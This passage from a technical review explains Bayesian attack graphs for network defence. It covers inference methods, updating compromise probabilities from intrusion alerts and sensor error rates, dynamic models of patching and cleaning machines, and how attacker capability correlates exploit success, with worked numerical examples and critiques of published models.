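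Lack of data remains a main obstacle to testing attack-graph algorithms, according to *Behind the scenes of attack graphs*, which provides a program that generates vulnerable networks with realistic connections and lists of flaws. Graphs built from these networks are still artificial, but their structure comes from how the machines connect rather than from randomly placed arrows.

### Choosing a method

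An analyst can check whether exact calculation is possible by choosing an elimination order, which is quick and gives the size of the largest cluster before the program builds any large table. If that cluster has up to about 25 nodes, the junction tree should run on an ordinary computer. Existing software includes the Python libraries pgmpy and pyAgrum, which *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) lists among the current tools.

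| Graph and question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| No loops | Belief propagation |
| One node's probability, needed once, with small clusters | Variable elimination with a good order |
| All nodes, or frequent updates, with small clusters | Junction tree |
| Large clusters, no evidence | Plain random draws |
| Large clusters, with evidence | Likelihood weighting |
| Large clusters, and a rough ranking needed quickly | Loopy belief propagation |

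For a large, dense graph, sampling seems a better default than loopy belief propagation, because more draws reduce its error and the analyst can estimate how much error remains. Loopy belief propagation gives no such estimate, and once it has converged, running it longer doesn't reduce its error.

### Larger graphs and learned estimates

Some recent work addresses an earlier bottleneck, generating the graph. When Li and Hale built their state-based graph of 5.9 million states on a computing cluster, doubling the threads on each computer roughly halved the time for the main search. Adding more computers made the whole job slower, because one of them had to collect and merge the partial graphs. With two computers and 40 threads on each, merging took 69 of the 137 seconds. Extra computers still add memory, which is often the tighter limit. Li and Hale computed no probabilities, and a graph of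 that size would be far too large for a junction tree unless its structure were very simple.

Another approach is to start the analysis before the graph is complete. Palma and Angelini (2023), in *It Is Time To Steer*, object that analysts usually have to wait until the whole graph has been generated. Palma, Cicimurri and Angelini (2025) develop the idea in *Progressive attack graph*, with a system that samples attack paths at random. Analysts can ask questions at any time and see how statistically reliable the current answer is. Decision trees, a simple form of machine learning, learn which vulnerabilities appear on the paths relevant to a question and steer the generator towards more such paths. This suits questions about the paths themselves, such as how many are short or severe. A compromise probability is harder to get from a sample because it depends on how the paths overlap, including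 those not yet found.

Automation can also reduce the work of building the model. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes Malcoda, a tool that collects data from a company's security products, builds an acyclic Bayesian graph and computes a probability for each machine and vulnerability. Malcoda was fast in a virtual company network, but its computational complexity was merely no worse than that of comparable models.

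A neural network can learn to estimate the probabilities directly. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) does this for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access rights. Its graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, takes an attack graph and a plan for blocking parts of it. It then predicts the probability that an attacker will reach the domain administrator's account, which controls the whole system. Training starts with situations where the attacker has already succeeded or run out of routes. It then works backwards through simulated attacks, so that the estimate for each situation agrees with the estimates for the situations that could follow.

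Once trained, such a network can assess many blocking plans quickly, without a separate calculation for each. But its predictions aren't guaranteed to be accurate, especially on graphs unlike those it was trained on. A defender could use it to narrow thousands of plans to a few, then check those with a junction tree or random draws.

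## How do intrusion alerts change the probabilities?

The compromise probabilities calculated in advance describe a network where nobody has yet seen an attack. Most companies also run an intrusion detection system (IDS), software that looks for signs of attack in network traffic or on individual machines and raises alerts. In a Bayesian attack graph, an alert is evidence about one node, and the analyst uses it to recalculate the others. The result is each node's posterior probability:

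Pr(X | evidence) = Pr(X and the evidence) / Pr(evidence)

Both terms on the right are sums over the joint distribution. An analyst can compute them by hand for a small graph, or use a junction tree or random sampling for a larger one.

### Updating forward and backward

In the four-node example, suppose an investigation proves that the attacker has root access to the FTP server (node A). A's prior probability was 0.606. Attacks through both B and C account for 0.4165 of that, and attacks through C only account for 0.0735. C's posterior probability is therefore (0.4165 + 0.0735) / 0.606 = 0.81, up from 0.49. By the same calculation, B's probability rises from 0.595 to 0.88.

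This is backward updating, from an effect to its probable causes. Forward updating goes from a confirmed step to the steps it makes possible. If the administrator learns that the attacker has achieved B, the probability of root access rises from 0.606 to 0.895. The table shows how each piece of evidence affects every node:

| Evidence | D (remote attacker) | B | C | A (root access) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
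| None | 0.70 | 0.595 | 0.49 | 0.606 |
| A has happened | 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1 |
| B has happened | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.895 |
| C has happened | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| A has not happened | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Proof of B also raises the probability of C, because it makes D, the presence of an attacker, certain. Part of C's rise after proof of A happens for the same reason. Knowing that there is an attacker raises C from 0.49 to 0.70, and learning that the attacker has root access raises it further to 0.81. For B, this second increase is only from 0.85 to 0.88. An administrator trying to trace the attacker's route should look only at the second increase.

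Proving one possible cause can also make another less likely, which statisticians call "explaining away". If the administrator proves A and then C, the probability of B falls from 0.88 back to 0.85. C always leads to root access in this example, so it fully accounts for A, and A is no longer a reason to suspect B.

The bottom row shows the probabilities when A is known not to have happened. The probability of C drops to 0 because the model assumes that the exploit from C to A never fails. If that exploit's probability of success were 0.95 instead of 1.00, there would still be a 3% chance that C had happened.

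### A shortcut that fails for B

Poolsappasit and colleagues also get 0.81 for C, but by a method that isn't correct in general. They use Bayes' theorem:

Pr(C | A) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(C) / Pr(A)

The calculation of Pr(A | C) averages over the two states of B, weighting them by B's unconditional probability, 0.6. It should use B's probability given C, which is 0.85. The error doesn't change the result here, because A is certain once C is true, whatever the state of B.

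For B, the shortcut causes an error. It gives Pr(A | B) = 0.49 × 1.00 + 0.51 × 0.65 = 0.82, while the correct weights give 0.70 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.895. This makes B's posterior probability 0.81 instead of 0.88, so the administrator would wrongly conclude that B and C are equally likely.

Their formula for several pieces of evidence has a related fault. It treats the evidence nodes as independent, so it divides by the product of their unconditional probabilities. If the administrator has confirmed both B and C, the formula gives the probability of a remote attacker as 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.70 / (0.595 × 0.49) = 1.43, which is impossible. Dividing by the true joint probability of B and C, 0.4165, gives the correct answer of 1.

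### An alert on the mail server

Muñoz-González and colleagues work through a more realistic case, using the small company network on which they tried loopy belief propagation. Before any alert, the database has a 79.9% probability of compromise. When the IDS reports that the mail server is compromised, that probability rises to 84.8%, assuming such reports are always right.

The rise is small because the mail server was already very likely to be compromised. The alert also gives little information about how the intruder got there, since the two computers that could have served as a stepping stone have the same posterior probability.

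The administrator next patches the flaw that leads from the mail server to the database, and the database's probability of compromise falls to 24.2%. In this calculation, the intruder still controls the mail server but can now reach the database only through the administrator's PC. Based on the two posterior probabilities, the patched exploit had about a 0.80 probability of success. The alert raised the database's risk by 5 percentage points, and the patch lowered it by 61. The same patch would have been the obvious choice before the alert, because the mail server was already the main source of the risk.

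### What an unreliable alert is worth

Real sensors miss some attacks and raise false alarms. Suppose a machine has a 1% prior probability of being compromised, and a sensor detects 80% of compromises and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy machines. Among 10,000 such machines, 100 are compromised and 80 of those cause an alert. Of the 9,900 healthy ones, 495 also cause an alert. So 80 of the 575 alerts, or 14%, come from compromised machines.

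A second sensor with the same error rates can add a lot or nothing, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes:

| Reports about the machine | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|
| No sensor | 1% |
| One sensor, silent | 0.2% |
| One alert | 14% |
| One alert, while an independent sensor is silent | 3% |
| Two independent alerts | 72% |
| Two alerts, the second from a sensor that copies the first half of the time | 22% |
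| Two alerts, the second from a sensor that always copies the first | 14% |

"Independent" here means that once we know whether the machine is compromised, one sensor's report doesn't help us predict the other's. Two products that match the same pattern in the same traffic are far from independent. If one sensor copies the other just half of the time, the probability falls from 72% to 22%. An analyst can represent the dependence by giving both reports a common parent, such as harmless traffic that resembles an attack, or can merge them into one report.

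When alerts from several sensors are merged into one report, that report needs its own error rates. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues, 2016) groups similar attack steps between two machines and gives each group a single sensor node. If such a node signals an alert whenever any of ten independent sensors does, and each sensor has a 5% false-alarm rate, the node's false-alarm rate is about 40%.

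Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching more attacks. A sensor that detected every compromise but kept the 5% false-alarm rate would raise the 14% only to 17%. Keeping detection at 80% and cutting false alarms to 0.5% would raise it to 62%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an IDS because intrusions are so rare compared with normal activity. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, says the required false-alarm rate may in some cases be unattainably low.

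An attack graph helps with this problem by giving each machine its own prior. If earlier evidence had put a machine's probability of compromise at 30%, the same alert would raise it to 87%. An alert on a machine the intruder could easily have reached deserves more attention than an identical alert on an isolated one.

Some sensors report a degree of confidence instead of a plain alert. If a sensor reports a 0.8 probability that a machine is compromised, Aguessy and colleagues set the machine's node to 0.8, which discards whatever the graph implied about the machine. But if the 0.8 means that the sensor's observations are four times as likely on a compromised machine as on a healthy one, a 1% prior should rise to only about 4%. The analyst therefore needs to know whether the sensor's maker has already allowed for how rare compromises are.

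### Keeping the report apart from the machine

Xie and colleagues use separate nodes for a machine's actual state and for what a sensor reports about it. The observation node is a child of the state node, and its table holds the detection and false-alarm rates. The analyst enters evidence only at the observation node, so the machine's state stays uncertain, as in the 14% calculation.

Xie and colleagues also attach each sensor's observation node to the node for what it can detect. Snort inspects network traffic and can detect an exploit on its way to a server, so its observation node is attached to the attack action node, which represents whether somebody is attempting the attack. Tripwire checks files for changes, which are a consequence of an attack, so its observation node is attached to the node for the attacker's ability to modify files. The distinction matters because attempts can fail.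 In the three-subnet network, even a perfectly reliable report that an intruder is trying the MySQL exploit would raise the probability that the exploit compromises the database only to 0.6.

Aguessy and colleagues attach the sensor to the attack step, which has only two states, "succeeded" and "failed". An alert about a failed attempt then counts as a false alarm, so their false-alarm rate has to cover failed attacks as well as harmless traffic.

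Muñoz-González and colleagues mention observation nodes as an option, but in 2016 they put the sensor's error rate, *p*<sub>e</sub>, into the compromise table itself. For a machine X that the intruder can attack only from Y, with exploit probability *p*, their table becomes:

Pr(X | Y is true) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) × (1 − *p*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *p*<sub>e</sub>

Pr(X | Y is false) = *p*<sub>e</sub>

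These are the probabilities of an alert about X for a sensor that never misses a compromise and has a false-alarm rate of *p*<sub>e</sub>. The table therefore describes the alert, but the node is supposed to represent whether the machine is compromised, because the next steps of the attack depend on that.

A short chain shows the consequences. Suppose Y has a 1% prior, the exploit from Y to X works with probability 0.8, and the exploit from X to a third machine, Z, works with probability 0.6. The sensor on X catches every compromise and has a 5% false-alarm rate. The two models give:

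| Model and evidence | Y | X | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation node, before any report | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Observation node, after an alert on X | 14% | 14% | 8% |
| Error term, before any report | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| Error term, after an alert on X | 14% | 100% | 62% |

After the alert, the models give the same increased probability, 14%, that the intruder has compromised Y, which comes before X in the attack graph. Their results for Z, which comes after X, differ greatly because the error-term model treats X as definitely compromised when it calculates what the intruder can do next. A defender using that model would rush to protect Z even though the alert is probably false.

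The error term also raises the probability of compromise when there is no alert. In the four-node example with no attacker, setting *p*<sub>e</sub> to 0.05 at B, C and A gives root access a probability of 13%. Muñoz-González and colleagues intend *p*<sub>e</sub> to cover missed attacks as well as false alarms, but it can only raise a machine's probability of compromise, so it cannot represent a missed attack.

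The same arithmetic is reasonable if the small probability represents something that actually compromises the machine. Aguessy and colleagues use this kind of leak for unknown attacks and model sensor errors in separate nodes. This design seems clearly better because an observation node has only one parent, so it adds very little computation, and an administrator can change a sensor's error rate without changing the attack probabilities.

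Xie and colleagues point out that attack action nodes have a similar benefit. If attackers start using a technique elsewhere in the network, the administrator can raise the estimated probability that they will try it here without changing the other numbers.

### Silence and missed alerts

The absence of an alert is also evidence, as the fall from 1% to 0.2% shows. Aguessy and colleagues set every deployed sensor to "no alert" until it raises one, and leave a node unset if no sensor covers it. Treating an uncovered node as "no alert" would make an unmonitored machine look safer than it is. Silence is weak evidence if the sensor misses most attacks. With a detection rate of 10% instead of 80%, it would lower the probability only from 1% to 0.95%.

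Treating the absence of an alert as evidence against an attack assumes that the sensor is working and that its alert would have arrived by now. An intruder who has taken over a machine may be able to switch off its sensor, in which case the absence of an alert is no evidence that the machine is safe. Alerts can also arrive late. If the administrator enters "no alert" too early, the model will lower the probability of steps the intruder has just taken.

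Xie and colleagues leave a missing alert unset instead, which lets the model estimate whether there should have been one. They tested the model in six simulated runs of one attack, in which an intruder moves from a web server to a file server, then plants a malicious program that takes over a workstation. The runs differed in which alerts were false, late or missing. They compared the model's estimates with a complete record of what had happened.

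In Xie and colleagues' main run, the model gave an 85% chance that a host-based sensor should have raised an alert, although none had arrived. They present this as the discovery of a missed alert. Later, when a sensor detected the malicious program, the model gave a 69% probability to the method the intruder had actually used to alter the file server's files and 58% to the other possible method. These add up to more than 100% because the intruder could have used both. Before the intruder had taken over the workstation, the model also gave a 60% chance that it was already compromised, which they call a weak false alarm.

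The details of this run are less encouraging than the paper's summary, in which most of the answers are described as reasonably close to the truth. After the first alert, the model gave the web server an 83% chance of being compromised, but the attack behind that alert had failed. The inference about the missing alert rested on the same evidence, because the model received nothing else until later. The file server's probability reached 53% after a report that somebody had changed a file on it. The intruder had compromised that server by then, but a legitimate user had made the reported change, so the model was right about the server partly by accident.

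False alerts did not always lead the model to the wrong conclusion. In another run, Xie and colleagues entered a false alert followed by a true report of a changed file, and the model gave a 75% probability that the file server was compromised and a 61% probability that the attack named in the false alert had happened. These six variations on one scenario, with error rates chosen by the researchers, show how the updating works but give little evidence of how accurate it would be on a real network.

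### Why the single best explanation can mislead

An administrator may want a single account of the attack instead of a list of probabilities. Liu and Man suggested in 2005 that an analyst could use the most probable explanation, which is the combination of values for all the nodes that is most likely given the evidence. Muñoz-González and colleagues argued against this in 2015. In their seven-node network, with no evidence of an attack, the most probable explanation is that the intruder has compromised every node except the final target.

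In the four-node example, before any evidence, the most likely combination is that all four nodes are true, with probability 0.4165. The next most likely is that nothing has happened, with probability 0.3. The most probable explanation therefore includes C, although C on its own is more likely to be false than true. The explanation as a whole is also probably wrong, because its probability is below 0.5.

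The most probable explanation can also understate the danger. If each of 20 machines independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the most probable explanation is that all of them are safe. But there is only a 12% chance that all 20 are safe, and on average two are compromised.

The seven-node result is absurd partly because the starting node is fixed at 1 and the graph has no attack action nodes, so it describes what could happen rather than what has happened. Adding action nodes with low priors would make "nothing has happened" the best explanation on a day without alerts. But reporting only the best explanation would still hide how likely the alternatives are. After proof of root access, for example, the probabilities are 69% for B and C together, 19% for B alone and 12% for C alone. Reporting all three, or the posterior probability of each node, would be more useful to an investigator.

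### How this works in practice

Most research that combines attack graphs with intrusion detection does not use Bayesian networks. *SoK*, a systematic survey by Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues (2026), covers 73 papers on the subject. Of these, 46 build attack graphs from alerts, 19 use a graph inside the detector, and 29 use one to check or interpret alerts afterwards, with some papers doing two of these. The survey's table lists only five papers as using a Bayesian network, a slight undercount because it lists none for Xie and colleagues.

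Most of these systems rely on sensors that look for known attack patterns in network traffic, because such alerts are easy to match to nodes in a graph. Alerts that only report unusual behaviour are much harder to match. Graph size is another obstacle, and only three of the 19 systems with a graph inside the detector explicitly support more than 100 nodes.

There is little evidence that these methods work on real alerts. Many of the papers use a dataset called DARPA2000, which according to Agiollo and colleagues contains only one kind of attack, attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic. It also lacks the network layout and the list of vulnerabilities that an attack graph needs. Many other papers use simulations or data that the researchers made themselves. Few public datasets combine recorded traffic with an inventory of vulnerabilities, so researchers have had little opportunity to check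 whether machines with a 70% posterior probability of compromise are compromised about 70% of the time.

Agiollo and colleagues ran an experiment on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset containing five days of traffic from 25 simulated users and a set of staged attacks. They first built a graph from all the known vulnerabilities, which had 11,842 attack paths. Keeping only those that matched the IDS's detection rules for the staged attacks left 360. They then gave a machine-learning detector an extra input indicating whether the graph contained an attack path between the sender and the receiver of each piece of traffic. In the main comparison, this improved the detector's accuracy by a little over one percentage point and reduced false alarms by a similar amount. The gains were larger when the detector had little other information.

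This is a favourable test, because the graph came from rules already known to match the attacks in the data. The test also didn't involve updating any compromise probabilities. The gains shrank but didn't disappear when Agiollo and colleagues added false paths to the graph.

In a variant of the experiment, the system dismissed any alert for which the graph contained no attack path. This also reduced false alarms, but the system would miss a genuine attack through a flaw missing from the graph. The rule sets the prior to zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. With a prior of 0.1% instead, three independent alerts from sensors with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would raise the probability to 80%.

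## How are patches and new exploits followed over time?

In the Bayesian attack graphs described so far, the flaws, patches and exploit probabilities stay fixed. In a real network, an exploit may become public one week and the administrator may install a patch the next, and an intruder can break in before the patch. A dynamic Bayesian network can represent this sequence with one copy of the graph, called a time slice, for each period. Additional arrows from one slice to the next allow last week's events to affect this week's probabilities.

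The model assumes that each time slice depends only on the one before it (the Markov property) and that the same rules link every pair of neighbouring slices. The modeller therefore specifies only the first slice and one set of linking rules, however many periods the analysis covers.

### Turning news about a flaw into a probability

Frigault, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network*, take their changing probabilities from CVSS. Version 2 has three optional "temporal" metrics, which scale down a flaw's base score:

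- Exploit code: 0.85 if nobody has shown that an exploit works, 0.90 for a proof of concept, 0.95 for functional code, 1.00 for code that works widely.
- Remediation: 0.87 if the vendor has released an official fix, 0.90 for a temporary fix, 0.95 for a workaround, 1.00 if there is no remedy.
- Report confidence: 0.90 for an unconfirmed report, 0.95 for an uncorroborated one, 1.00 once the vendor or other evidence confirms the flaw.

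The model multiplies the base score by all three multipliers and divides by 10 to get the exploit probability for that period. Since the base score includes the damage an exploit does, the result has the same weaknesses as other probabilities derived from CVSS. The range is also narrow, because the multipliers can lower a score by at most a third in total. CVSS version 4.0 no longer has the remediation and confidence metrics, so this method would need new inputs today.

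The arrows between slices represent the rule that a flaw exploited in one period counts as exploited in the next with probability 1. If the attacker has not exploited it, they try again in the next period, with that period's probability of success. Frigault and colleagues call this a simple choice and say that more realistic ones exist.

Their example has two flaws, with base scores of 7.5 and 10.0, which the attacker must exploit in that order. With unproven exploit code, the exploit probabilities are 0.64 and 0.85, so the attacker has a 0.54 probability of exploiting both in the first period. Under the persistence rule, this rises to 0.82 after two periods and 0.93 after three, even if nothing about the flaws changes.

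The result therefore depends heavily on the length of a period, which CVSS doesn't specify. If 0.64 is the chance of exploitation over a whole year, a model with monthly slices should use about 0.08 per slice. Like the LEV formula, the model treats the periods as independent. That assumption is doubtful if an exploit failed because it doesn't work on that machine.

Frigault and colleagues also run the model in reverse, inferring a score multiplier from the chance of exploitation, to help the people who maintain CVSS scores. If incident reports suggest a 0.66 chance that attackers exploit the first flaw, its multiplier must be about 0.66 / 0.75 = 0.88. This falls between two official levels for exploit code, and the model uses the previous period's level to help choose between them. Frigault and colleagues test neither use on data from a real network.

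### A public exploit, then a patch

Suppose the first flaw is on a web server and the second is on a database server behind it. At the start of period 1, widely usable exploit code appears for the web server's flaw, and no fix exists. The exploit probability for that flaw rises from 0.64 to 0.75, while the database flaw's stays at 0.85. By the end of the period, the attacker controls the web server with probability 0.75 and the database server with probability 0.64.

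A patch becomes available at the start of period 2. The next table shows the probabilities at the end of that period, depending on what the administrator does. The calculations assume that all patching and cleaning happens at the start of the period and always works, and that an intruder on the database can't attack the web server from there.

| What happens at the start of period 2 | Attacker holds web server | Attacker holds database |
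|---|---|---|
| No patch after all | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| The vendor releases a patch, but nobody installs it | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| The administrator patches the web server | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| The administrator cleans the web server without patching it | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The administrator patches and cleans the web server | 0 | 0.64 |
| The administrator patches the web server and cleans both | 0 | 0 |

The second row uses the CVSS multiplier of 0.87, which reflects only that a fix exists. The risk to a particular network depends on whether its administrator has installed the fix. In the third row the fix is installed, so the exploit probability for the web server is 0 and no new attacker can get in.

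But the database's compromise probability still rises, from 0.64 to 0.73. An intruder who took the web server in period 1 keeps it after the patch, and one who failed to get into the database in that period can try again. Cleaning alone removes the intruder but leaves the flaw open for the next attack.

Jiang and colleagues build this distinction into their simulated contest between an attacker and a defender. Each flaw has a patch status, and each asset is either uncompromised, partially compromised or fully compromised. A "patch" action changes only the patch status, and a "reset" action changes only the level of compromise. The defender can read the patch status from system logs but has to infer the level of compromise. In each step, the simulation updates the patches before it determines which attacks succeed, so a patch installed in the same step as an attack takes effect first. This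 does no harm if a step lasts an hour, but it overstates the defender's success if a step lasts a month.

### Carrying each machine's state forward

In Frigault and colleagues' model, an attacker can get through several machines within one period. A stricter Markov version makes each machine's state depend only on the states of all the machines in the previous period, so an attacker moves at most one step per period and, in the two-server example, can't reach the database before period 2.

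*Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (Adhikari, Chaulagain and Subbarao, 2026) simulates four mobile sensing agents that search for a moving target. The target can attack an agent that comes too close and feed false distances into its measurements, and the compromise can spread to other agents. Each agent is a node in a Bayesian attack graph and, once compromised, stays compromised for the rest of the mission.

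The model keeps a probability for every combination of healthy and compromised agents, and revises these probabilities in two stages:

1. Predict: multiply the current probabilities by a transition matrix, which holds the chance of moving from each combination to each other one.
2. Update: multiply each predicted probability by the chance of the latest monitoring reports under that combination, then rescale so that the total is 1.

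For example, the web server's predicted probability of compromise after period 1 is 0.75. Suppose its monitor, which misses 20% of compromises and never raises a false alarm, reports nothing. The probability falls to 0.75 × 0.2 / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25) = 0.375. If the flaw is still open in period 2, the probability rises to 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.84, and is then updated using the next report.

Adhikari and colleagues treat an agent as compromised if its probability of compromise exceeds 0.5, and they then ignore its measurements. This threshold gives the fewest mistakes on average, but it gives equal weight to trusting a compromised machine and distrusting a healthy one. The web server, at 0.375, would be treated as healthy, which few administrators would accept.

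In 104 of 250 simulated runs, the first agent to locate the target was vulnerable to its attacks. The group found the target again every time, whereas a comparison system without attack detection followed a false position with high confidence. This supports the framework as a whole but doesn't isolate the attack graph's contribution, because the comparison system also lacked the recovery procedure. Two of the four agents were also designed to be immune to attack.

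All arrows in the Markov version point forward in time, so cycles need no special treatment. An intruder can go from machine X to machine Y this week and back to X next week without creating a cycle in the graph, because X this week and X next week are different nodes.

### When machines can be cleaned

Monotonicity fails if an administrator can take a privilege back from the attacker by reinstalling a machine. *Optimal Detection for Bayesian Attack Graphs under Uncertainty in Monitoring and Reimaging* (Kazeminajafabadi, Ghoreishi and Imani, 2024) adds this possibility to the Markov model. It uses "reimaging" to mean any attempt to remove a compromise, and an attempt fails with probability *α*. Reimaging can fail because the attacker has stolen passwords that still work after the reinstallation.

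For a healthy OR node *j* that nobody cleans, the probability of compromise in the next period follows the noisy-OR rule:

1 − (1 − *ρ*<sub>j</sub>) × ∏ (1 − *ρ*<sub>ij</sub>)

Here *ρ*<sub>j</sub> is the chance of a direct attack from outside, *ρ*<sub>ij</sub> is the chance of an attack from neighbour *i*, and the product covers only the neighbours that are already compromised. For an AND node, the probability is 1 − (1 − *ρ*<sub>j</sub>) × (1 − ∏ *ρ*<sub>ij</sub>) if all the neighbours with arrows into it are compromised, and *ρ*<sub>j</sub> otherwise. A node that is already compromised stays compromised with probability 1. If the administrator cleans a node, the model multiplies the applicable probability by *α*. Cleaning therefore also protects against attacks in the same period, unlike in the table above, where an attacker could retake the web server immediately.

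Repeated attacks push the compromise probability towards 1 unless compromised machines are cleaned, in which case it can settle at a lower level. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each month of compromising a healthy machine, and the administrator has a 30% chance of finding and cleaning a compromised one. In the long run, the machine is compromised 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25% of the time. With no cleaning, the probability would be 72% after a year and still rising.

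This separates whether the attacker holds a machine now from whether the attacker has ever held it, which are the same under monotonicity. In the last row of the table, the attacker certainly no longer holds the database, but there is still a 0.64 chance that somebody got in and could have copied the data. Because reinstalling a server doesn't retrieve stolen files, a model of data theft needs a separate node for "the attacker has copied the data" that stays true whatever happens to the server. Stolen passwords similarly need a node that becomes false only when the administrator changes them.

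Cleaning nodes also makes intruders harder to track. Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues tested their detector on a 10-node graph with a 20% chance of missing a compromise and a 20% chance that cleaning fails. The detector was more accurate without any cleaning than when the administrator cleaned two randomly chosen nodes in each step. Without cleaning, the attack spreads to the whole network and stays there, so the nodes' states are easier to infer. High detection accuracy can therefore be a sign that the defence has failed. The detector's error was largest when cleaning worked about half the time.

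The paper proves that its detector has the lowest possible mean squared error. This holds only if the model's exploit probabilities and error rates are correct. The simulated attacks follow those same probabilities. The sensor study uses an earlier version of the method from Kazeminajafabadi and Imani (2023), *Optimal monitoring and attack detection of networks modeled by Bayesian attack graphs*, which also monitors more nodes when the expected error exceeds a limit the user sets.

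### What tracking costs

A dynamic model of a 100-node graph with weekly slices has 5,200 nodes after a year. A program doesn't need to keep them all, because the next slice depends only on the latest one. But an exact calculation has to keep the joint probabilities of all the nodes in that latest slice. Machines that aren't neighbours become dependent through their shared history, so a sparse graph simplifies the calculation only at first.

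| Nodes | Combinations of states | Entries in the transition matrix | Entries that can be above zero without cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 billion |

The full matrix for 20 nodes takes 8,192 gigabytes, as much as the joint table of a static graph with 40 nodes. The last column is smaller because a compromised machine stays compromised unless someone cleans it, so cleaning removes part of this saving. The exact method is therefore practical for four sensors or ten servers, but not for a company network.

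Random sampling scales much better. A program can simulate 10,000 intrusions and move each one forward one period at a time. For 100 nodes over 52 weeks, this takes 52 million node updates, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. When an alert arrives, a particle filter copies the simulated intrusions that fit it well and drops those that fit badly. The result is approximate, and a rare intrusion may disappear from the sample before any alert points to it.

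### Rebuild the graph or track the intruder?

Muñoz-González and colleagues accept that the theory behind Frigault and colleagues' model is correct but doubt that the model is worth the effort. They would rather recompute a static graph as scores change over days or weeks. On their example of a small company's network, building the junction tree and computing every probability took less than 0.05 seconds.

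Rebuilding the graph is a convincing way to estimate what an attacker who starts today could reach. An administrator planning next week's patches, for example, needs only the current flaws and exploit probabilities. The approach is much less convincing if an intruder may already be inside the network, because a rebuilt graph doesn't record earlier exposure.

In the two-server example, a static graph rebuilt after the administrator patches the web server gives both machines a compromise probability of 0, while the dynamic model gives 0.75 and 0.73. If the patch had come before the public exploit, both models would correctly give 0. The static graph can't distinguish these two histories because the network looks the same at the end of both. It also can't incorporate a later alert proving that the web server is compromised, because it already gives that event a probability of 0.

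Fast exploitation widens the gap. Suppose a working exploit appears six hours after a flaw's disclosure, the administrator installs the patch 48 hours after disclosure, and an attacker has a 2% chance of getting in during each of the 42 hours between. The chance of a break-in is then 1 − 0.98<sup>42</sup>, or about 57%. If this happens between two weekly rebuilds, neither shows the danger. A dynamic model with weekly slices could miss it too, unless the analyst enters the exposure afterwards.

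The premise that scores change slowly is weaker than it was in 2015, particularly if AI shortens the time to exploitation. But faster change alone is not an argument against rebuilding the graph, because rebuilding it every hour would take little computation and would show the danger while it lasted. The stronger objection is that rebuilding loses the history of that danger, since the probability would return to 0 once the patch was in place.

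Restoring it by giving each machine in the rebuilt graph its old compromise probability as a starting value causes an error if the graph treats those values as independent. In the example, the starting values are 0.75 for the web server and 0.64 for the database, and the database's probability after the patch comes out at 0.87 instead of 0.73. This happens because anyone who already holds the database must have come through the web server, and independent starting values leave out that connection.

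Stored simulations avoid this because each one records which combination of machines the intruder holds. When a patch or a new exploit arrives, the analyst changes the exploit probability and continues the same simulations from that point. This method seems better than a fresh static graph or an exact dynamic model for a network that may already contain an intruder. But a static graph is simpler for comparing patches before an attack.

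## What happens when one attacker's skill affects every step?

In the usual attack graph, each exploit's success is a separate random draw, so success at one step doesn't make success at the next any more likely. In a real attack, the same people carry out every step with the same tools, often against machines that one administrator set up in the same way. An intruder who has broken into a web server is probably better than average at breaking into servers. Exploits therefore tend to succeed or fail together, even on routes that share no steps.

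### A node for the attacker's capability

An analyst can represent this by adding a node for attacker capability, with an arrow to every exploit that takes skill. The defender never observes this node directly. Each exploit gets one probability for each level of capability, and once the level is fixed, the exploits are independent again. If *p*<sub>i</sub>(*c*) is the probability that exploit *i* works for an attacker of level *c*, then for *n* exploits in a row:

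Pr(all succeed) = Σ<sub>c</sub> Pr(*c*) × *p*<sub>1</sub>(*c*) × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>(*c*)

For *n* alternative exploits:

Pr(at least one succeeds) = 1 − Σ<sub>c</sub> Pr(*c*) × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>(*c*)) × … × (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>(*c*))

Suppose the attacker is highly capable with probability 0.2. A highly capable attacker succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, and any other attacker with probability 0.15. The average probability of success at each step is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3.

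An ordinary graph would contain only the 0.3 probability for each step, so an attacker's chance of completing three steps in a row would be 0.3³ = 0.027. With the capability node, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³ = 0.149, more than five times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the highly capable attackers, who complete the chain 73% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the others.

For alternative exploits, the ordinary graph overestimates the probability of compromise instead. If the attacker needs only one of three exploits to work, the ordinary graph gives 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, but adding the capability node gives 1 − (0.2 × 0.1³ + 0.8 × 0.85³) = 0.51. The probability is lower because a highly capable attacker hardly needs the extra exploits, and a less capable one usually fails at all three.

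Evidence about one step now changes the probabilities of the others. After one observed success, the probability that the attacker is highly capable rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6, and the chance that the next step succeeds rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A second success raises the chance of a further success to 0.83. A failure at the first step would have lowered the chance of success at the next step from 0.3 to 0.17. A confirmed break-in should therefore make the administrator more worried even about machines that aren't on the intruder's route, although it doesn't show which way the intruder is going.

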